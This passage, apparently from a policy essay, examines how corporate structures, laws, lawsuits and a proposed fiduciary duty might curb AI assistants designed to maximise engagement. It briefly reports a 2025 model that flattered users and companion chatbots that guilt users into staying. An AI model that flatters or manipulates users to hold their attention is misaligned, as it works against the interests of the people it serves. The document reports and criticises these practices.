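The foundation owes some of this power to public officials. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, but they set conditions instead. California's agreement confirms the foundation's control of the board and allows the foundation's Safety and Security Committee to halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not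 shareholders' returns. An ordinary public benefit corporation only has to balance the two.

An attorney general can enforce these conditions from outside the company, while most of the other arrangements in this section have no outside enforcer. Attorneys general don't need to own shares to act, and they have no stake in OpenAI's growth. But the officials change at elections, and they could agree to relax the terms.

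Many directors of OpenAI's foundation have divided loyalties. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that they also sit on the company's board, where "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is only an observer on the company's. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Aprill also said that OpenAI has to disclose so little that outsiders have trouble judging how well it is governed.

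These powers cover only part of OpenAI's promise about time spent. If a new model flattered people as badly as the one from April 2025, the committee could treat that as a safety problem and stop the model, whatever the A/B test had shown. But setting a target for daily users is a business decision, and unless someone could connect the target to a particular danger, the directors would be free to weigh it against other considerations.

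### Ecosia and Proton put control beyond sale

Steward-ownership addresses the other common cause of broken promises, the owners' wish to cash in. It keeps voting rights with people or a foundation bound to the company's mission, and limits how much money anyone can take out. Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, adopted it in 2018. Its founder, Christian Kroll, and co-owner Tim Schumacher gave up their right to sell the company for gain or draw profits from it. The Purpose Foundation holds a small share that lets it veto any attempt by a later owner to reverse the arrangement.

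That blocks the sort of sale that led BeReal to introduce ads, but it doesn't stop a company from pursuing engagement. A good cause can be as strong a reason to increase use as a shareholder's demand. Ecosia earns its money from ads on search results, mostly supplied by Microsoft and Google, so it gains when people search more. For years it showed users a counter of the trees their searches had helped to plant, which would be considered an engagement device on any other site.

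Ecosia publishes monthly financial reports, which have typically shown income of a few million euros. It has lasted about eight years under this structure, but the structure limits its capital because investors are unlikely to buy shares they can never sell at a profit. In 2024, Ecosia and the French search engine Qwant set out to build a European search index through a joint venture that, unlike Ecosia, was open to outside investors.

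Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, is closer to a test for AI assistants. In July 2025 it released Lumo, an assistant that runs on openly available models, carries no ads and stores conversations in a form Proton cannot read. A year earlier, Proton's founders had donated shares to a new nonprofit, the Proton Foundation, which became the main shareholder and can block a change of control. A Swiss foundation has no owners, and a public authority checks whether it follows its stated purpose. Andy Yen, who runs the company, also sits on the foundation's board, so the foundation is not fully separate from the company.

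Proton lives mainly on subscriptions and describes itself as profitable, though it doesn't publish full accounts. It raised about $550,000 from the public in 2014 and took a small venture investment the following year. It built its business before placing it under a foundation's protection, so it is poor evidence that a young company could raise money with that protection already in place. It also uses other developers' models, which avoids the expense that makes leading AI companies so dependent on investors. Neither foundation seems to have faced a serious offer to buy the company it protects.

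### One company's restraint can help its rival

All these devices bind one company and leave its competitors free. Suppose two assistants have 50 million users each, and each user is worth $10 a year. A company can spend $50 million a year on making its assistant harder to put down, which wins 10 million users from a rival that does not do the same. The first company's yearly profit depends on what both do:

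| | Rival holds back | Rival chases attention |
|---|---|---|
| **Company holds back** | $500 million | $400 million |
| **Company chases attention** | $550 million | $450 million |

The company earns $50 million more by chasing attention, whatever its rival does. But if both chase it, each ends up with its original 50 million users and earns $50 million less than if neither had. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise to pause training regardless of what its competitors did.

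A $100 million fine for chasing attention would make holding back the better choice, whatever the other company does. A company that chased attention alone would earn $450 million instead of $550 million, and if both did, it would earn $350 million instead of $450 million. But regulators have to catch offenders. If they catch one in four, the fine must exceed $200 million to have the same effect on a company that weighs the odds of being caught. Outsiders can't see which metrics a product team follows, so a rule about visible features is easier to enforce than one about motives.

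The example assumes that the two companies take users only from each other. If compulsive design also draws people away from sleep or television, a common rule would cost the whole industry money, and both companies would have reason to lobby against it.

### What the first laws require

American states have begun by regulating companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 each time. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires similar reminders for users of any age, but only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

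Neither of these laws does much about engagement. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial would rarely have used the chatbot long enough to see a three-hour reminder. An early draft of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part.

Washington State went further in 2026 with a law, due to take effect in January 2027, that requires operators to keep companion chatbots from using manipulative engagement techniques on minors, such as making a young user feel guilty for leaving. Five of the six companion apps in the audit of goodbyes used similar techniques. A regulator can test for them by opening an account and trying to leave, without seeing any internal metrics.

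State laws bind every company that serves people in the state, but legislatures can amend them and Congress can override them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome, though he asked that any federal law replacing them leave state child-safety rules in place.

European regulators have started with social media. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and its personalized feed. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can fine TikTok up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. The Commission also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. The act is meant to cover addictive design more broadly, but Parliament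 and the member states have to agree on it before it becomes law, which usually takes years.

### Juries have begun to judge design

In the United States, federal law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have instead sued over addictive design features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent toward a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million in all. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, in a case about child exploitation and misleading safety claims as well as design. The companies said they would appeal.

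Even the larger sum was less than a day's revenue for Meta in 2025. The Los Angeles verdict matters more for what it implies about thousands of similar claims. If 5,000 of them each won $6 million, the total would be $30 billion. Plaintiffs can also demand internal documents that show which metrics a team was trying to raise, and the other devices rarely give outsiders that access. But people can sue only after they have been injured, and a jury decides about one person at a time.

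A developer has less legal protection if its own chatbot writes the harmful words. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers, so those cases will not produce a ruling on how far a developer is liable for the way its chatbot holds users' attention.

### Should developers owe users loyalty?

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, proposes a duty that would apply before anyone was hurt. Fiduciaries, such as trustees and lawyers, have power over other people's interests and must not use it to benefit themselves. Lange argues that a developer takes on this role when it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites reliance over weeks or months. The duty would be demanding for an AI companion, but it would also cover a general assistant that someone had long used and trusted with personal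 information.

Public benefit law expressly provides that directors owe no duty to users, whereas Lange would start from a duty of loyalty to them. A trustee who puts trust money into her own venture is at fault even if the venture succeeds. Under such a duty, a developer that let its interest in retaining users shape a model would likewise be at fault, even if no user suffered. No one would have to prove harm, which is hard to do when the effects of heavy use are as small and uncertain as they were in the trials.

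Lange sees no such conflict in signals that track real benefit to users. A satisfaction rating is an imperfect guide, and relying on it is at first a matter of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the rating misleads and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create the conflict directly.

A company would first have to eliminate the conflict. If it could not, it would have to neutralize the conflict or, failing that, stop the conflicted activity. It would neutralize the conflict mainly by separating the teams responsible for engagement from those that design and train the model. Lange adds independent review, records of the reasons for each decision that affects users, and identifiable people who are accountable for those decisions.

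OpenAI's experience in April 2025 suggests that the separation has to extend to the company's leadership. The Model Behavior team, already separate from the product team, had doubts about the flattering model, but the company released it anyway. A wall between teams would have kept the engineers from training the model to increase return visits, but the company could still have released whichever version happened to produce the most visits. The review and the records might have helped more, because someone would have had to write down why the A/B result outweighed the warning.

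Selling subscriptions would not rule out a conflict of interest either. Under Lange's account, even Kagi and Anthropic would have one whenever their need for renewals or paid use led them to design features that put revenue ahead of the user. Lange accepts that fiduciaries may run profitable businesses, so a court would have to decide whether an improvement serves users or merely keeps them paying, and the same feature often does both.

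Lina Khan and David Pozen raised broader objections in 2019 to an earlier proposal that would have covered all digital platforms. They argued that a company whose income depends on using people's attention has a conflict built into its business, which a duty of loyalty may not remove. Courts would struggle to enforce such a duty on behalf of millions of users with different interests. The duty's respectable label might also reassure legislators who would otherwise break companies up or ban the practice. Lange replies by limiting the proposal to assistants that people rely on over time, and by offering it alongside regulation.

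That reply answers the third objection better than the first two. Lange describes how a company should organize itself, but doesn't set out a remedy that an individual user could seek in court. Until a legislature or a judge adopts the duty, a developer that ignored it would face only criticism.

The proposal could also work against some careful companies. Its second duty, a duty of care, would require developers to watch for harm that builds up over months, which a user reading one conversation at a time would miss. Lange admits that being able to observe users this way is a form of power over them. Proton has deliberately given up that power with Lumo, whose stored conversations it cannot read. A strict duty to monitor would therefore favor companies that keep everything their users write, including those with the strongest commercial reasons to study it.
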